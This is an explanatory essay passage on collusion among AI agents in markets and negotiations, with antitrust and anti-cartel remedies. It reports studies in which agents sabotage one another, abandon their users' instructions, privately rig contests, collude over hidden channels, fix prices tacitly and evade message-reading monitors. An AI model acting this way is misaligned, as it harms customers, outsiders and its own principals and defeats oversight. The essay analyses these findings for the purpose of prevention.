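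Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a case that comes closer to bargaining than most. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With many models, the copies sabotaged each other's work and locked each other out. Runs with Mythos 5 almost always ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages, and the losers handed the program over, abandoning what their users had asked for. One agent had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

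A truce was clearly better than sabotage, but a residents' delegate that gave up on quiet nights because it had lost a contest its members never authorised would still have failed them. In many of the peaceful runs the agents also asked a human to step in, which a delegate should do before it concedes.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether some agents on a team would favour each other over their teammates. The simulated tasks included scheduling meetings, sharing out software jobs and moving patients between hospitals. All the agents had instructions to pursue the team's goal, but two also had a private channel. In 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates with the channel than without it. An AI judge that read the messages found a clear rise in collusive language in only two models.

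Nakamura and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of hidden collusion, but the evidence is thin. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move either way, 11 or more of the 19 would show an advantage about a third of the time. A second channel also makes it easier for two agents to coordinate innocently, and in one published exchange an agent suggests avoiding duplicate work. The result was much clearer when the experimenters told pairs to maximise their joint reward, since 15 of the 19 models then gained an advantage. Some agents also plotted in writing and then chose harmless actions, so an auditor who reads only the messages can infer collusion that isn't there or miss collusion that is.

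In the hospital task, coalitions got their way more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. In a negotiation, the equivalent would be the agent that runs the platform or releases the money.

### How a cartel holds together without a contract

Companies that secretly fix prices can't sue a member that cheats, but the prospect of future profit deters cheating. Suppose two sellers can make a total profit of 10 in every round, 5 each, by charging a high price. Either could charge slightly less and take the whole 10, but the other would then compete so fiercely that neither would earn anything from the next round on.

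With a discount factor of *d*, staying in the cartel is worth 5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² + …, which equals 5/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 10. The cartel therefore lasts only if *d* is at least 1/2. The economist James Friedman analysed this kind of arrangement in 1971, and the general condition is:

*d* ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit)/(deviation profit − competitive profit)

Here that gives (10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = 1/2. The value of *d* depends on both patience and the chance of meeting again. If sellers value the next round's profit at 95 per cent of today's but have only an even chance of another round, *d* is 0.475 and their cartel collapses. With ten sellers, each would get 1, so the minimum *d* would rise to 0.9.

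AI agents make some of this easier, because they can notice a price cut and respond within seconds, which leaves a cheat little time to profit. They could also make collusion harder. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, mentions models in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to cut prices when they expect high demand. Suppose both sellers know that the market is worth 20 this round and 10 in every later round. A seller who cheats earns 20 now, while one who stays loyal earns 10 now and 5 in each later round, so the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

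The deal between the factory and its neighbours is an ordinary contract that a court will enforce, so it would hold without tacit cooperation, even if the two sides never met again. Tacit cooperation matters more where groups can't put their agreement in writing. For example, two hospitals that hire from the same pool of nurses might each have a delegate that bargains with that hospital's union every year. If each delegate learned that a generous offer would set off a bidding war, both could keep pay down without communicating.

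*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that help collusion survive: a small group that meets repeatedly, members who can see what the others do, barriers to newcomers, and weak monitoring by regulators. Yearly talks between a few large employers and unions fit these conditions much better than a single dispute over a factory permit does.

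### What agents do when told to make money

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels without human help. Seemingly innocuous phrases in the agents' instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and concern about price wars was part of the explanation. Stanford Computational Antitrust has since published simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann in which two competing sellers also kept prices high without being told to. A phrase in an employer's mandate could therefore change how its delegate treats rival employers, even if nobody thought the phrase was about rivals.

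Agents that can talk to each other form cartels openly. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an online forum post, three buyers and three sellers traded in an eight-round auction. The instructions told each agent to maximise its total profit, made the chat channel optional and didn't mention collusion. Sellers often agreed on minimum prices or took turns to win. An AI judge scored each game for illegality from 0 to 10, and the share scoring 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

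The judge was OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the 13 models tested. The instructions may have encouraged the behaviour too, because they described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks. An agent might take that to mean that legal compliance was handled elsewhere.

One variation stopped sellers from messaging one another, and the judge then found collusion between buyers and sellers. In one game, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask for 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. The judge scored this 9 out of 10 for collusion. Such an agreement defeats the purpose of a sealed auction, but in an ordinary negotiation, agreeing on a price is what delegates are supposed to do.

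Anthropic ran a simpler market in which three to eight agents sold goods that each bought wholesale for 10. Each agent pursued only its own profit. Agents given a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had set explicit price floors by the third round. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny when they could not communicate directly, by reading a public list of offers.

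Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with identical costs also end up with identical prices, at or just above 10, when they compete hard, and Anthropic doesn't say what prices the silent agents charged. Copies of one model may also reach the same number independently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a piece of their work the same name. This similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated game where each agent could cooperate or cheat, all of them cheated at the same moment and did worse.

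Some evidence goes against a general tendency to collude. In *Experimental Evidence on How Gen AI Pricing Agents Compete—or Collude—Without Human Input*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues found that advanced models set prices at competitive levels. They describe their test as small and conclude that the risk depends heavily on how sophisticated the agents are and how often they interact.

The sellers had the same interests and met round after round, whereas opponents such as a factory and its neighbours want opposite things and may negotiate only once. But a group that tells its delegate to get as much as it can gives it much the same instruction as the auction's designers gave. These agents did what their principals asked, at customers' expense.

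### Do copies of the same model stick together?

If both sides rent the same model, their agents might cooperate more easily. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models proposed and voted on rules for legal dilemmas such as a self-driving car crash. The agents had no profit goal, but each scored 10 points if its proposal won and 5 if the vote was tied. Agents that had just received a vote from another agent returned it 45 per cent of the time in groups of five copies of one model, and 16 per cent of the time in groups of ten different models.

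Part of the difference comes from group size. An agent voting at random would pick any given supporter one time in five in a group of five, but one time in ten in a group of ten. Copies of some models also voted for themselves most of the time, which is odd for allies. Hota and Jokinen treat those results as descriptive because each model played only four games against its own copies.

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, expect that sellers relying on the same model will inherit the same leanings and may settle into stable collusion without communicating. But in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), reported in *Institutional AI*, pairs of the same model divided a market between them about as much as pairs of different models did. So requiring the factory and its neighbours to use different models might do little to prevent collusion, although it would still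 stop one flawed model from misleading both sides.

### A ban in writing and a ban with fines

The main purpose of that experiment was to compare ways of preventing collusion. It used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, and both had instructions to maximise profit. They couldn't exchange messages, but they could see past prices and output, so each could gradually specialise in one product and leave the other to its rival. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules:

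| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 79,829 |
| A written ban in each firm's instructions | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Automatic monitoring, warnings and fines | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. A mandate forbidding a delegate to collude may therefore achieve very little by itself.

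In the version with fines, an ordinary program monitored output and market shares. A firm that seemed to be dividing the market first got a warning, then fines that started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and could reach 100 per cent, and in rare cases a suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again. As with fines for false claims, the expected penalty must at least match the extra profit from collusion. The announcement alone was seldom enough, and the program had to warn or punish at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

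These results probably overstate how well the system works. The program punished the same patterns that the experiment counted as collusion, so a firm could do well by merely appearing not to collude. Profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rules, but some of that drop was the fines themselves. The main measures also show how the firms divided the market, not what customers paid.

The method would also be hard to apply to the factory case. In a market, a program can calculate a competitive benchmark, and market shares are easy to observe. But a 10 million settlement looks the same whether or not it ruins the air in a village, so a monitor would have to measure the smoke instead of examining the negotiation.

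### Tools from human cartels

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that societies use against human collusion into five groups and suggest an equivalent of each for AI agents:

| Measure | Example among people | Possible version for delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The World Bank bars colluding contractors from its projects | Cut off an agent's tools or suspend it from a platform |
| Leniency | The first cartel member to confess escapes a fine | The first agent to hand over its logs keeps its principal out of trouble |
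| Monitoring | Regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Compare agents' messages with what they do |
| Market design | Sealed bids let a cartel member cheat unseen | Keep rival employers' offers secret from one another |
| Governance | Independent observers attend construction tenders | An observer checks each draft for harm to outsiders |

Sanctions work only if their target persists, and a supplier can change an agent slightly and release it as a new one. It is also hard to prove which part of a model produced a collusive move, or whether the move was intentional. These problems are smaller if the penalty falls on the principal, because a factory, for example, will still be there next year. But a residents' group with no money may have little to lose.

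Leniency has worked well against human cartels. When the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. An agent has no money of its own to protect, so it might not report suspicious proposals unless instructed to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents involved in a recent attack had tried to report or stop the rest. Leniency also can't expose the chimney deal, since a party that has broken no law has nothing to confess.

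Krier wants public records of every negotiation. These would help the village find out about the chimney, but they would also help two hospitals collude to hold down nurses' pay, because each could check every year that the other had not offered more. The European Commission faced a similar problem when container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements, and it made them stop. For negotiations between groups, a sensible compromise might be to publish anything that affects outsiders immediately, such as the height of a chimney, and the financial terms only after a delay.

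All of these tools need a definition of collusion, which Idowu and colleagues consider an open problem. If the definition is too broad, agents may stop cooperating even when cooperation helps everybody. Krier's digital union shows how similar collusion and acceptable cooperation can be. When 10,000 residents agree on one price for their consent and refuse to undercut one another, they behave just like a sellers' cartel. A trade union does the same with wages. People who approve of the residents but not the cartel are judging who has the power and who pays, and a program can't read either from a pattern of offers.

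### What competition law forbids and what it protects

American law bans cartels but exempts ordinary union activity. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal even if the price is reasonable. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and together with later laws it created the exemption for unions. Other groups that set prices together can't count on this protection, even if their cause is sympathetic. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients and had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. AI delegates could organise a similar boycott among thousands of self-employed people in an afternoon.

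The law also requires an agreement, so competitors don't break it merely by watching and matching each other's prices. Anthropic's agents with the private channel would have left written evidence of an agreement, but those that only read the public listings might have broken no law, even if customers had paid just as much. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* warns that agents' learned coordination could resemble collusion unless design or regulation restrains it. If two companies merely tell their agents to maximise profit, a prosecutor may find no agreement in the instructions.

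Joint lobbying gets almost the opposite treatment. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid competitors to seek such laws together, even if they want to damage a rival. Four years later, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* extended this protection to lobbying of government officials. The combined rule, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, rests partly on the right to petition the government and doesn't cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit brought only to burden a competitor.

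*Pennington* also shows how groups with opposed interests can combine against a third. A small mining company claimed that the miners' union and the large coal producers had conspired to drive small mines out of business. They had allegedly asked the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage that small mines could hardly afford for companies selling coal to a federal agency. The Court held that this request was protected whatever its purpose. But the union had also allegedly promised the large producers that it would impose their wage scale on the small ones, and the Court held that such a promise would cost the union its exemption from antitrust law. The union and the large producers could therefore lawfully ask the government to raise wages at small mines, even to drive those mines out of business, but could not lawfully agree to do so themselves.

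AI delegates for a union and a large employer could find that kind of deal very quickly, because it benefits both principals at a competitor's expense. They could then draft the petition together. The theory behind the doctrine is that an official will hear from the other side and weigh its interests, but a small mine can object only if it knows about the request.

Lobbying has weaker legal protection when a private body makes the decision. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, although many governments routinely adopted the association's code. A company that packed a private negotiating platform with friendly agents might also be denied protection.

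The village downwind gets little help from any of these rules. Competition law protects customers and competitors, and the village is neither. It would probably have to rely on environmental law or sue over the smoke, and the prospect of having to compensate it could do more to deter the deal than any monitoring of the delegates. The factory and its neighbours would share 4 million from the original deal, so they would have no reason to sign if they expected to owe the village more than that. If they expected to owe only 1 million of the 6 million the village loses, they would still sign and have 3 million to divide.
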